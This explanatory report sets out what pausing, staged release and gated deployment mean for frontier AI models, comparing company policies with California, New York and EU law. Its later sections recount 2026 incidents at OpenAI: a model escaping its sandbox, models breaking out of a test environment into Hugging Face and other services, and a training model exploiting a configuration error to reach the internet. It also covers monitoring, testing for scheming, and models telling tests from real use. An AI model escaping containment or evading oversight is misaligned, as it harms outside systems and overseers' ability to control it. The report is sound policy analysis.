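# Pausing, staged release and gated deployment of frontier AI models: what the terms mean

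## What can be restricted in the life of a frontier model

Pausing, staged release and gated deployment are ways of holding back an artificial intelligence (AI) model. A company may stop work on the model for a time, release it to users in steps, or make its use depend on an approval or a test. AI companies use these terms for their most capable models, and a few governments have begun to turn the companies' risk practices into legal duties. But the terms are imprecise. A company that announces a pause may have stopped training a model, barred its own staff from using it, or only delayed its launch, and in each case other work on the model continues.

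The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses "frontier AI" for particularly capable general-purpose AI, which can write, program and answer scientific questions without specialising in any of them. Which models count as frontier changes as each new generation sets a new standard. Regulators have tried to fix the definition by the number of operations used in training. The European Union's AI Act set a threshold of 10^25 operations, and an American executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set one of 10^26 (Basdevant, François and colleagues, 2024, *Towards a Framework for Openness in Foundation Models*).

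Training produces *weights*, the numbers that set the strength of each connection in the model's neural network. A company stores them as files and usually has many sets. Basdevant and colleagues list base weights, checkpoints saved partway through training, versions adapted to particular tasks and compressed copies. "The model" in an announcement may mean one of these or all of them. Running the weights to get an output is *inference*, and it happens every time a customer asks a question, a tester sets a problem or an employee gives the model a task. A model does nothing when nobody runs its weights, but a thief can still copy them, so a company that stops all inference still has to guard the files.

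### From pre-training to retirement

Developing a model begins with *pre-training*. Developers give it billions or trillions of examples of text, images or sound, and an algorithm adjusts the weights whenever the model gets something wrong. According to Bengio and colleagues, this takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. A company can halt a run, keep the latest checkpoint and resume later. Most other work can continue in the meantime. The company can still offer older models to customers, prepare data for the successor and use the idle chips for another run, perhaps on a different model.

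*Post-training* then refines the base model into something people can use. Much of it is *reinforcement learning* (RL), in which the model attempts tasks and a scoring procedure rewards good outputs and penalises bad ones. The score may reflect human preferences or an automated check, such as whether a mathematical answer is correct. RL involves a great deal of inference because the model must generate the outputs to be scored. It may also involve *tool use*, in which the model operates other software, such as a web browser or a computer that executes code. A model in training can therefore act on other systems before anyone has decided to release it. A company can pause some of this training without pausing all of it. It can stop one RL run and continue the rest, or stop only the runs in which the model can execute code. Meanwhile, pre-training of the next base model can proceed and staff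 can keep using an earlier checkpoint.

*Evaluation*, the systematic testing of what a model can do and how it behaves, accompanies these stages. Microsoft's policy, excerpted in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) by the research organisation METR, schedules initial tests during pre-training, after pre-training and before deployment. Under OpenAI's looser *Frontier Governance Framework*, risk assessment "may take place throughout a model's lifecycle".

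Test results matter because many companies tie restrictions to a *capability threshold*, a predefined level of dangerous ability at which the company's policy requires stronger *safeguards*. Safeguards are measures that reduce the risk from a model. Some are trained into the weights, such as a tendency to refuse harmful requests. Others are applied outside the weights, such as classifiers that screen requests and answers, account monitoring, and security against theft. The choice of threshold can determine how early in a model's life a restriction applies. In version 2 of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, which METR quotes, a model at the "High" level must have security controls during development and adequate safeguards before deployment. A model at the "Critical" level must have adequate safeguards during development as well, whether or not the company ever plans to release it.

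A company can also stop evaluation. Testing whether a model can break into computers means letting it try, so a company has reason to stop if the test environment can't contain the model. But if training continues meanwhile, the company ends up with a stronger model that it understands less well. Even when testing goes ahead, it could miss a dangerous ability, because models now distinguish a test from real use more often, according to Bengio and colleagues. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) reports that outside testers typically get limited model access, technical information and time. Giving them access to examine a model does not amount to deploying it.

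Employees of the company that built a model often use it long before the public hears of it. This is called *internal deployment* when they use the model for work other than testing it. In *AI Behind Closed Doors*, Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expect the most advanced systems to be deployed internally first, and some never to be released. OpenAI had GPT-4 available internally for six months before its public release, according to *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* (2025).

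The internal version may also be more powerful than the public one. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (Kwon and Casper, 2026) describes "helpful-only" models, which comply with any request, and internal systems with permission to read a company's private code or launch training runs. At this stage, a company can restrict staff use of the model or the model's permissions. It might bar all staff from the model, or let them keep using it as a chatbot but remove its ability to run code. Training and testing can continue in either case. Restricting only the public release leaves internal use and permissions unchanged.

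The next stage is release to selected outsiders. Microsoft's policy, as excerpted by METR, provides for sharing a model first with defined groups of trusted users to learn how it performs in use before general availability. These customers usually reach the model over the internet, through a website or an *application programming interface* (API), which lets one program call another, while the weights stay on servers that the company controls. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, points out that a company that hosts the model and chooses its users can revoke their access. The company can also keep the first group and admit nobody else, which looks much like a pause from the outside.

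*General availability* opens the model to any customer who accepts the ordinary terms. Customers get a system, which combines the model with filters, an interface and perhaps search or other tools. ChatGPT is a system, for example, and GPT-5 is a model inside it. A company can therefore withdraw a single feature, tighten a filter or slow the service down without changing the model's weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for matching access to capability, lists monitoring, throttling, revocation, patching and retirement as controls that should remain after a frontier model is released. If the company shuts down the public service, approved customers and employees may still have access.

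A developer that publishes a model's weights loses most of those controls. Anyone who downloads the file can run it without the developer's monitoring and can remove safeguards more easily than an API customer could. The developer can delete its download page, but existing copies will still work. As Bengio and colleagues write, such models "cannot be recalled once released". Any restriction on publishing the weights therefore has to be imposed beforehand. Developers can also limit who receives the weights. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) proposes that only credentialed researchers should be able to download the weights of some risky but scientifically useful models. Solaiman is cautious about such schemes because researchers share files within their circles and the developer cannot fully monitor what they pass on, but she still sees some value in the barrier.

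At the end of a model's life, the company *retires* it, usually by ceasing to serve it. Unless the company commits otherwise, it may keep the weights and its staff may keep running the model. An earlier version (2.2) of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in the passages that METR reproduces, distinguished withdrawing a model from deleting its weights. If the company could not make a deployed model safe enough, it would replace the model with a less capable one and might restore the original once the required safeguards were ready. If it could not secure the weights against theft, it would delete them, which cannot be undone.

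In practice, these steps overlap and repeat. Developers alternate between training and testing, update a model while customers are using it, and start on the next model well before releasing the current one. At any moment, a company is likely to be carrying out several of these steps with the same set of weights.

### Six questions for one announcement

Suppose a company posts a single sentence, "We have paused our new model." A reader would still need to know which activity has stopped, for whom and for how long, who decides on the pause, what will end it, and who outside the company can check. The table gives three invented sets of answers, and the announcement would be true under each.

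| | A pause in training | A pause in internal use | A pause in release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which activity? | One RL run | Coding and research work by the model | The public launch |
| For whom? | The team that runs the training; other staff keep the last checkpoint | All employees except the safety testers | The public; forty approved customers keep access |
| How long? | Two weeks | Until a new monitor works | No date |
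| Who decides? | The head of research | An internal safety committee | The chief executive |
| What ends it? | The date | The monitor catches an agreed share of bad behaviour in a trial | Nothing stated |
| Who can check? | Someone with access to the computing records | An auditor with access to the usage logs | Anyone can see that there has been no launch |

Under the first reading, the company could launch the model tomorrow from the checkpoint it already has. Under the last, the company is still training the model, and its engineers and forty customers are still using it. Other readings combine entries from different columns, and the original sentence is consistent with them too.

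Companies' policies treat the activities separately. Of the twelve policies that METR compared in December 2025, nine contained conditions for halting deployment and eight contained conditions for halting development. Amazon, Naver and xAI had the first kind without the second, while Magic and NVIDIA had the second without the first. In July and August 2026, OpenAI disclosed pauses of three different activities. By its own account, it paused inference in its research clusters for runs that could execute code. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that it paused its largest planned RL run. The forum post *openai has already ended an internal pause* recounts that it paused internal use of a model that had escaped its sandbox, the closed environment meant to contain it.

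People tend to ask which activity is paused and forget to ask what would end the pause. A pause is a stop that someone intends to lift. Unless the company gives a date, an event or a standard of evidence for lifting it, an outsider cannot tell it from a cancellation or from a delay that would have happened anyway. Even a stated ending may be loosely defined. In the internal case just mentioned, OpenAI restored access weeks later under new monitoring, and the post criticises the company for having no properly formalised standard for doing so.

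Restrictions are hardest to check when they apply to private activity. A public launch produces user reports, press coverage and scrutiny from competitors. Internal use, Kwon and Casper argue, produces none of these, so outsiders learn only what the company chooses to disclose. The same is true of most training. In the third column of the table, an outsider can at least confirm the launch with a web browser, but they have to take the other two columns on trust unless the company opens its records.

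### Two senses of "gated"

"Gated deployment" is ambiguous in another way, because a gate can stand in front of people or in front of the next step.

In the first sense, a gate selects users. Solaiman describes gating as a selective process that developers use to block high-risk or out-of-scope uses. Some gates are much more selective than others. Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, lets developers mark a model as gated. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (2025) explains that users often get access to these models just by agreeing to share a username and an email address. By contrast, the highest tier in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* admits only vetted organisations with approved purposes. Both are *gated access*, and neither commits the developer to admitting more users later.

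The second sense comes from engineering, where a gate is a checkpoint between phases of work. *Edge AI Deployment Beyond Models* (2026), on AI in industrial devices, divides a project into five phases and sets a gate for each phase after the first. The first gate requires the device to start up reproducibly before anyone connects cameras or microphones to it. *AgentAssay* (2026), on testing software agents, defines a *deployment gate* as a rule that takes in test results and returns one of three decisions. If the tests pass and cover enough of the agent's behaviour, the agent goes into service. If they fail, the rule blocks it. If the results are inconclusive or the coverage is too thin, a person decides. This third outcome matters when reading a company's promise, because if a manager decides the doubtful cases, the gate's strictness depends on that manager.

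The idea in these two papers also applies to frontier models, though neither paper is about them. Google DeepMind's policy, in METR's excerpts, includes a deployment gate: a model that has reached one of the policy's capability thresholds can be deployed externally only after an internal body has judged the *safety case* adequate. A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the activity is safe enough to proceed. The gate does not determine who may use the model afterwards, which could be ten customers or everyone.

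A company that announces "gated deployment" may mean either that fifty approved organisations have the model today and it plans no wider release, or that nobody outside the company has the model yet but everybody will once it passes its tests. The first is gated access, which limits who can use the model, and the second is a deployment gate, which sets the condition for lifting a restriction.

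## What counts as deployment in company policies and in law

The word "deploy" has no settled meaning, so a promise not to deploy a model can cover different things. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI disclosed that it had paused the internal deployment of a long-horizon model, one built to work through a long task without a person directing each step. This was the model mentioned earlier that had escaped its sandbox. OpenAI called the model deployed because people inside the company were already using it. Most outsiders would have assumed it was not deployed, because OpenAI had not released it.

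OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal deployment and external deployment. During research, the company keeps the model in sandboxes. Once the model is in internal deployment, employees can let it reach more of the internet, the company's Slack messages, its code repositories and its internal infrastructure, according to *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情*, a report on the post by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. A mistake by the model can then do much more damage, even though nobody outside the company has received the model.

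### Four legal terms, side by side

Legislators have mostly based their definitions of deployment on supply, meaning when a developer hands a model to someone else. The definitions differ on who must receive the model and whether a developer's own use can also count.

| Law and term | What a developer must do for the term to apply | Does the developer's own use count? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53: "deploy" | Make a frontier model available to a third party | No, but separate duties apply to internal use |
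| EU AI Act: "making available on the market" | Supply an AI system or general-purpose model for distribution or use on the Union market, in the course of a commercial activity | Not on the wording |
| EU AI Act: "placing on the market" | Make the system or model available on the Union market for the first time | Not on the wording, though a recital extends the idea to some internal use |
| EU AI Act: "putting into service" | Supply an AI system for first use in the Union, for its intended purpose | Yes, but only for systems, not for models |

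California enacted SB 53 in September 2025. It applies to models trained with more than 10^26 operations, including later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), part of a collection of AI laws, contains an unofficial copy of the text. Under its definition, a developer deploys a model by making it "available to a third party" to use, modify, copy or combine with other software. Making the model available to a single recipient is enough, even if there is no public launch or charge and the recipient never runs it.

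The act's one exception is that giving a third party the model is not deployment if the "primary purpose" is to develop or evaluate it. Without this exception, every outside safety test would count as deployment, and the developer would have to publish its transparency report, which must summarise its risk assessments, before the testing began.

California's law distinguishes internal use from deployment and attaches different duties to each. Its definition of catastrophic risk lists development, storage, use and deployment as separate activities. A large developer, with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a framework that describes how it reviews risks when it decides to deploy a model "or use it extensively internally". The framework must also cover catastrophic risk from internal use, including the risk that a model gets around the company's oversight. But the developer must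 publish a transparency report on a particular model only when it deploys the model, so it could use one internally for a year without having to publish a report on it. For internal use, it sends summaries of its risk assessments to a state office, and those summaries are exempt from public records requests.

The act does not define "extensively" or "third party", so both terms will be hard to apply. A company has some freedom to decide when its internal use is extensive enough to need a review. Employees are presumably not third parties, but a subsidiary or parent company is a harder case. The act defines "affiliate" and counts an affiliate's revenue towards the developer's, but leaves open whether giving an affiliate the model amounts to deployment.

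New York's legislature began with a wider definition. In the version of the RAISE Act it passed in June 2025, deployment included a company's own use of a frontier model as well as making the model foreseeably available to others. There were exceptions for training or developing the model, evaluating it and complying with the law. That version also barred large developers from deploying a model if this would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm, so it would have restricted some models used only inside the company. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act in December 2025 after agreeing on amendments with the legislature. The amendments rewrote the act to follow California's law, under which a company's own use is not deployment. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

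### Purely internal use under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act does not define "deploy", but it defines a *deployer* as a person or organisation that uses an AI system under its own authority, except for personal, non-professional purposes. If a hospital buys a diagnostic system, the hospital is the deployer and the company that built it is the *provider*. Under California law, by contrast, the developer is the one that deploys. A company that promises European regulators something about "deployment" should therefore make clear whether it means supplying the system itself or its customers' use of the system.

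The Act's duties for general-purpose models fall on providers that place them on the Union market. A company that keeps a model internal has not supplied it to anyone, so on the wording of Article 3 it has not placed the model on the market. "Putting into service" includes a provider's own use, but the term applies to AI systems, not to models. However, employees usually use a model through an interface, tools and instructions built around it, and together these could make up a system that the company has put into service for its own use.

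Recital 97, part of the explanatory text that precedes the Act's articles, addresses the connection in three steps:

- If a provider builds its own model into its own system and then puts that system into service, the model should count as placed on the market.
- The duties for models should nonetheless not apply to purely internal processes, so long as these are not essential to providing a product or service to third parties and do not affect people's rights.
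- Models with *systemic risk*, which the Act presumes above its threshold of 10^25 operations, should always be subject to the relevant duties.

Frontier models normally belong in that last group, and the sentence about them can be read in two ways. It may cancel the exemption for internal processes, so that the Act covers a frontier model in internal use even if no customer ever sees it. Or it may mean only that the exemption does not remove the duties for a frontier model once it is on the market. The words "always be subject" favour the first, wider reading. A company would reply that a recital can guide the interpretation of an article but cannot create a duty that the article lacks, and that Article 3 refers to supply. *Internal Deployment in the AI Act* examines arguments on both sides.

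The European Commission, which enforces these duties, partly addressed this question in its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose models. Its examples of placing a model on the market include using it for internal processes that are essential to a product or service for third parties, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but they show how the Commission is likely to argue. They leave much room for dispute about what is "essential". The term easily fits the work of AI agents that maintain the code for a company's public chatbot, but it fits less well if the agents only run experiments for a model the company might sell next year.

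The Act also excludes research, testing and development on a system or model before it reaches the market or enters service, though this exclusion does not cover testing in real-world conditions. A company could argue that the exclusion covers its internal research agents, but it applies only to work *on* a model. Engineers who use an unreleased model to write code for its successor are developing the successor and using the unreleased model as a tool. The more of its research a company hands to such a model, the harder it is to describe the model as only an object of research.

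### How Anthropic and OpenAI use the word

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) does not define "deploy", but it distinguishes between "publicly" and "internally" deployed models, and the distinction determines what Anthropic must publish and when.

Every three to six months, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report on the dangers of its models and its reasons for continuing. The report covers all publicly deployed models. It covers an internally deployed model only if Anthropic determines that the model could pose risks from high-stakes misalignment or automated research, and that these risks significantly exceed those of models in an earlier report. High-stakes misalignment concerns AI systems with enough access and autonomy to plausibly sabotage important work. The report must include any internal model that Anthropic deploys for large-scale, fully autonomous research.

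Anthropic must also publish analyses of some new models between reports. If it publicly deploys a model that is significantly more capable than those whose risks it has already analysed in public, it must publish an analysis at that point. If it internally deploys a model that poses significantly greater risks of misalignment or automated research, it has 30 days from when it determines that the model meets this description, not from the first day of use. For example, if staff start using a model on 1 March and Anthropic makes the determination on 20 March, the analysis is due by 19 April, seven weeks after use began.

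The rule therefore informs the public about internal deployment without delaying it, since staff can keep using the model while colleagues write the analysis. In its next Risk Report, Anthropic must discuss how it decided to deploy such models internally and whether those decisions still look reasonable. The rule also leaves out chemical and biological weapons, which do count when Anthropic deploys a model publicly. This may be because the weapons threat Anthropic had in mind in 2025, according to a note in the policy's change log, involved many users reaching an unguarded model, which is more likely after a public release.

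Under its *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a voluntary policy on severe risks, OpenAI assesses deployments, and one model can have several. The framework applies to "any new or updated deployment" that could plausibly reach a capability threshold whose risks OpenAI has not already addressed. Letting customers fine-tune an existing model or releasing its weights can count if the change makes the earlier assessment out of date. California's transparency report, by contrast, is due for a new or substantially modified model, so a company that opened an unchanged model to a new form of access would probably not owe another one.

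OpenAI's framework covers "significant agents deployed only internally" if they substantially advance the capability frontier. The safeguards it requires depend on the type of danger. If a model reaches the framework's High level in biology, OpenAI requires safeguards against misuse before external deployment. If it reaches that level in cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires safeguards against misalignment for "large-scale internal deployment". For a model at the High level in AI self-improvement, the framework lists only security controls, although such a model would be most useful inside an AI company. OpenAI gives no figure for "large-scale". If it is unclear whether the framework covers a model, an internal advisory group decides.

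When this version appeared in April 2025, the forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed its attention to misalignment during internal deployment, which the previous version had barely mentioned. But the post objected that OpenAI had not stated how confident it must be in its safeguards, so the framework "isn't much of a commitment". That criticism is especially strong for internal deployment, because outsiders cannot observe it. The wording may soon change, as OpenAI was revising the framework in August 2026, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

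The second document is the Frontier Governance Framework, which OpenAI (2026) published in May to explain how its practices meet the Californian and European rules. OpenAI applies the risk process in this framework to models deployed "externally, and in some cases internally". The internal cases are limited to risks from models circumventing oversight. SB 53 is broader because it requires a framework to cover catastrophic risk from internal use in general, with circumvention as one example.

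A few pages later, OpenAI uses the word differently, treating deployment as separate from internal use. If a model's remaining risk is acceptable, the company may approve it for continued development and "internal use", and the model "may be deployed". Under the same passage, a model with unacceptable risk "is not deployed" unless OpenAI adds sufficient mitigations. That would keep employees from using the model if deployment includes internal use, but would only keep it from customers if deployment means external release. The passage doesn't make clear which meaning OpenAI intends, so an outsider who wanted to hold the company to the broad meaning would have to argue for it.

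"Pre-deployment testing" has the same problem. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 03* (2025) records whether AI companies said their external pre-deployment safety tests came before or after broad internal deployment. One company said it had completed all external tests for scheming, cyber-offence and situational awareness (for instance, whether a model understands that it is being tested) before broad internal deployment, while another said its external tests came afterwards. Both could call the tests "pre-deployment", but the second company's model was already in wide use internally when the testers finished.

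### Four cases

The definitions agree about a model that anyone can use. They diverge as the group of users shrinks.

| Case | California SB 53 | EU AI Act | Anthropic's policy | OpenAI's Preparedness Framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Offered free of charge to everyone | Deployed | On the market, if offered in the Union as part of a commercial activity | Publicly deployed | Externally deployed |
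| Previewed by twenty customers | Deployed, unless evaluation is the primary purpose | On the market once a customer in the Union gets it | Unclear, as "publicly" has no definition | Externally deployed |
| Given to an outside evaluator | Not deployed | Normally not on the market | Unclear, as neither adverb fits well | Part of the testing, not a deployment |
| Used only by the company's own research agents | Not deployed, but internal-use duties apply | Disputed | Internally deployed | Internally deployed, and covered if the agents substantially advance the frontier |

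The European definition expressly includes models supplied free of charge, and California's does not mention price. The European definition also requires a commercial activity, but this should make little difference to an AI company, since a free chatbot attracts paying customers and is part of its business. The requirement might matter to a hobbyist who posts a model online. Publishing weights for free also counts. The EU exempts some open-source models from certain documentation duties, but exempt models still count as being on the market, and models with systemic risk do not get the exemption.

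When a company gives a model to a small group of customers first, it often calls this a preview, which suggests that the real release is still to come. California's definition of deployment does not distinguish between the two. If twenty businesses receive the model on 1 May and everyone else gets it on 1 August, the company deployed it on 1 May, and its transparency report was due by then.

The company might answer that the customers were evaluating the model. That would be convincing if it had hired them to look for faults and they did nothing else with the model. It would be much less convincing if they used the model in their own businesses and occasionally sent feedback, because evaluation would then be a by-product. SB 53 contains no test for which of several purposes is primary, so the answer would probably have to come from contracts, payments and records of use. In Europe, the customers'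 location matters too. If all twenty are American firms using the model in America, the company has not yet placed it on the Union market.

Anthropic's wording is least clear about a preview for twenty firms, which is plainly not internal but is hardly public either. According to the change log, Anthropic used to divide deployments differently. The policy's 2024 version required intensive adversarial testing for systems with general access. It grouped deployments to "sufficiently trusted users" with internal use and safety testing, and required a combination of access controls and monitoring for all three. Under the current version, if the preview counts as public, Anthropic must publish an analysis of a much more capable model when the preview begins. Otherwise, it can wait until a wider launch.

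In November 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce, which will study its models in a secure, on-site environment (OpenAI, *Our first phase of embedded assessments*). According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will examine whether selected models, including some that OpenAI has not released, could covertly work against their developers' intentions. Goodfire will analyse models during training to help debug them.

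California's exception covers both Apollo's work, which is evaluation, and Goodfire's, which is closer to development. The exception depends on the purpose of the access, not on the kind of organisation that receives it. If a company also let an evaluator use an unreleased model for the evaluator's own commercial software, the recipient's status as an evaluator would no longer be enough to show that the company had not deployed the model. In Europe, testing before a model reaches the market is normally outside the EU AI Act, but a trial in real-world conditions may not be.

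Both companies call running their own research agents internal deployment. Under California's definition it is not deployment, however many agents are running, because no third party has the model. The company may still have to consider the risks as part of its framework if the use is extensive. In Europe, whether it counts depends on how essential the agents' work is to the company's products and on how one reads the recital's sentence about systemic risk.

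A model can act on other computers while it is still in training, before anyone has deployed it, even inside the company. IT之家 reports that in September 2026 a research model in training at OpenAI exploited a configuration error and gained limited access to the internet. Preventing this would have required a restriction on training rather than a promise not to deploy the model, even internally.

OpenAI's long-horizon model had passed that boundary. It was in use inside the company but had not been supplied to customers, so it was deployed in the company's own vocabulary but not under California's definition. On 20 July 2026, OpenAI could truthfully have told a Californian regulator that it had never deployed the model and, in the same week, told the public that it had paused the deployment.

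## Pausing training and other development work

On 20 July 2026, the day it disclosed that pause in internal deployment, OpenAI also shut down the service its training runs used to execute code. RL training fell sharply while teams adapted to a more restricted version of the service, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The shutdown stopped much of the training, even though OpenAI had not told everyone to stop, because a model that is learning to program needs somewhere to run its programs.

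A *development pause* is a temporary stop to work that builds or tests a model. The work might be pre-training, reinforcement learning (RL), any training run above a set size, evaluation, or inference with tools. Stopping inference with tools would also stop much of the RL, but not pre-training, which doesn't need tools. A limit on size would stop the largest runs of any type, but a company could still do as many smaller runs as its chips allow.

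### Two proposals from 2023

An early and well-known definition of a pause comes from *Pause Giant AI Experiments*, an open letter from the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a think tank, dated 22 March 2023. FLI asked all AI labs to stop training systems "more powerful than GPT-4", then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include "all key actors". If the labs did not arrange the pause quickly, FLI wanted governments to impose a moratorium. No leading lab adopted the proposal.

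According to the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (2023), published nine days after the letter, other AI research and the use of systems already on the market could continue. To judge before training whether a system would be more powerful than GPT-4, FLI suggested using the amount of computation as a proxy and pausing runs above some threshold, but it did not propose a number.

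A threshold like this has to count later training too, as California's SB 53 does. Otherwise, a lab could keep its pre-training just below the limit and then improve the model through smaller reinforcement learning runs.

FLI was less clear about how the pause would end. It was to last at least six months, during which labs and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, audited by outsiders, that would make systems safe "beyond a reasonable doubt". But FLI accepted in the FAQs that this work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months", and the letter leaves unclear whether training could restart before the protocols were finished. That uncertainty also weakens FLI's answer to the worry that other countries would catch up, which relied partly on six months being too short. They would have longer if the pause lasted until the protocols were ready.

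Later in 2023, Alaga and Schuett, in *Coordinated pausing*, proposed that a test result should trigger a pause. Their scheme has five steps:

1. Developers or outside auditors test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as finding software vulnerabilities or helping to develop biological weapons.
2. Each time a model fails, its developer pauses work on it and on similar models.
3. Other developers are told about the failure and pause their work on similar models too.
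4. The developer contains the model, investigates why it failed and adds safeguards.
5. Developers resume work once they reach a safety threshold.

During the pause, developers would stop training the model that failed and models like it, including fine-tuning, and delay scheduled training runs. They would not deploy these models, and they would restrict access to similar models already in use, which is only possible if they have not published the weights. They would also stop publishing related research, so that others could not quickly build a model with the same abilities. Alaga and Schuett think developers should arguably stop doing the research too, but are less certain about this. A single failed test could therefore cause a development pause, a delayed release and a suspension at once.

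They suggest making it harder to leave a pause than to enter one. Before work resumes, a model might have to pass harder and more varied tests than those it failed. They leave it to later research to set the thresholds and define which models count as similar, and they expect that whoever decides will need some discretion.

Who decides depends on which of four versions of the scheme is in force:

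- Under voluntary pausing, each developer decides for itself, with only public pressure to hold it to account.
- Under a pausing agreement, the developers sign a contract and decide together, though this may breach antitrust law.
- Under a mutual auditor, the developers all hire one auditor and resume only with its permission.
- Under pausing requirements, the law obliges developers to pause and a regulator decides when they can resume.

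Alaga and Schuett consider the mutual auditor especially promising because it would have many of the benefits of a law and developers might accept it. They favor voluntary pausing least because a developer that tests its own models can, deliberately or not, run the tests in a way that keeps its models below the danger threshold.

The pauses of 2026 were voluntary in this sense. Most followed an incident, although one followed the results of a company's own tests.

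### OpenAI's restrictions in July and August 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face and four other services. OpenAI described its response in a post on 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The post covers four restrictions, two of which concern Astra, a model OpenAI was preparing for release.

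| | Inference with tools | RL on models meant for deployment | The largest planned RL run | Astra work in less secure environments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Which activity? | Running frontier models in research clusters where they could execute code or use tools with internet access | RL training of the latest models | One large run, apparently for a future version of Astra | Astra training, evaluation and other workloads that fell short of the strictest security standard |
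| For whom? | Researchers; customers kept their access | The teams training those models | The team responsible for the run | Researchers using Astra |
| How long? | From about 20 July; some code execution returned "fairly quickly" and the rest case by case | Two weeks | Until 28 August; no starting date given | From 7 August; many workloads still paused on 18 August |
| Who decides? | OpenAI, which named no person or body | The same | The same | The same |
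| What ends it? | Clearance of each workload under new controls | Nothing stated beyond the two weeks, which OpenAI used to secure and test its systems | New safety and security requirements being in place | Moving each workload to an environment that meets the standard |
| Who can check? | No outsider named | No outsider named, though OpenAI later published a chart of its RL computing | No outsider named | No outsider named, though the same chart covers Astra |

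The Astra restriction was the one that followed test results. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level in cybersecurity, the highest in its Preparedness Framework. It then required Astra to run only in more secure research environments. Workloads already in those environments could continue, and OpenAI moved its safety and alignment research into them first.

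Even the two-week pause was only partial. OpenAI later described it as a pause in "certain frontier training", including some of Astra's. Some Astra-class RL experiments ran between 20 July and 6 August, and most of the computing power they used went to testing the new security measures. OpenAI did not explain what the rest was for. It also did not mention pre-training in any of the four restrictions, so nothing in the post suggests that pre-training stopped.

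According to OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), the company had restarted the large RL run by 1 September but was still holding back some smaller experimental runs. OpenAI lifted the pauses in stages over at least six weeks.

OpenAI's figures also give a sense of how much the Astra restriction slowed the company. In the week after 7 August, the computing power allocated to Astra-class models fell by 59.2 per cent. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2 per cent, which made up for about 85 per cent of the loss. These figures imply that Astra had been using about a quarter of the total and that the total fell by only about 2 per cent. They cover only the RL work that OpenAI analysed.

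How much it matters if a lab moves its chips to other models depends on the purpose of the restriction. If the aim was to keep a model with dangerous hacking abilities out of poorly secured environments, moving the chips does no harm. But FLI wanted to end a race towards ever larger models, and a pause with that aim would fail if labs moved their chips from one very powerful model to another. Alaga and Schuett expected chips to fall idle and cited earlier advice that developers should plan which other projects could use them, but their scheme ruled out using them for similar models.

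Headlines about the August post were often broader than the post. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) refers to "some aspects of AI training" and reports that smaller runs and work on customer products continued, but its title could suggest that all training had stopped. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* was more precise because it specified the one run that was still on hold. Heath (2026), in *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training*, called it a slowdown in the headline and a pause in the line below. Both words were accurate, because OpenAI had stopped some of its RL and was training more slowly as a result. OpenAI wrote that it had "temporarily slowed the pace of scaling".

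### The September pause

A month later, OpenAI announced a pause that sounded much broader. It followed the 20 September incident mentioned earlier, in which a model in training gained limited internet access. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused "all other training, evaluation, and inference with tool-use (defined broadly)" for its most capable models, according to the incident report quoted in Business Standard's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs*.

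| | The run in which the incident happened | Other work on the most capable models |
|---|---|---|
| Which activity? | One training run | Training, evaluation and inference with tools |
| For whom? | The team training that model | OpenAI's own staff, judging by its later reference to "internal inference" |
| How long? | Permanently | Between 6 and 11 days |
| Who decides? | Staff stopped it by hand, and OpenAI decided not to resume it | OpenAI, which named no person or body |
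| What ends it? | Nothing | Confirmation that the gap was closed, and further red-teaming (deliberate attempts to break the system's defences) |
| Who can check? | No outsider named | No outsider named |

Although the press reported everything as one pause, OpenAI cancelled the original run. It said it would not resume training that model.

The run also continued for longer than it should have. An automatic stop failed, which left staff unsure whether they were supposed to stop the run themselves. They stopped it about two and a half hours after a human reviewer acknowledged the alert. Under the monitoring rules in the August post, staff have 30 minutes to establish that an alert of the highest priority is a false alarm, and are expected to pause the activity if they cannot. If the September alert had the highest priority, staff missed the deadline by about two hours.

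The scope of the wider pause is ambiguous. If "with tool-use" applies only to inference, OpenAI stopped all training and evaluation of its most capable models, but if it applies to all three activities, pre-training could have continued. Business Standard reported a pause in "all training", in line with the first reading. When OpenAI later announced that work had restarted, it mentioned only RL training and internal inference, in a statement quoted by The Tribune. This is some evidence for the second reading, since OpenAI would probably have mentioned pre-training if that had stopped too, but it is not conclusive.

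OpenAI also gave two versions of what would end the pause. In its incident report, the conditions were confirming that the gap was closed and doing more red-teaming. The company told the press that it would resume only when "confident that we have additional safeguards" in place, which is a looser standard because only OpenAI can say whether it is confident. It added that it expected to have to "hit pause" again.

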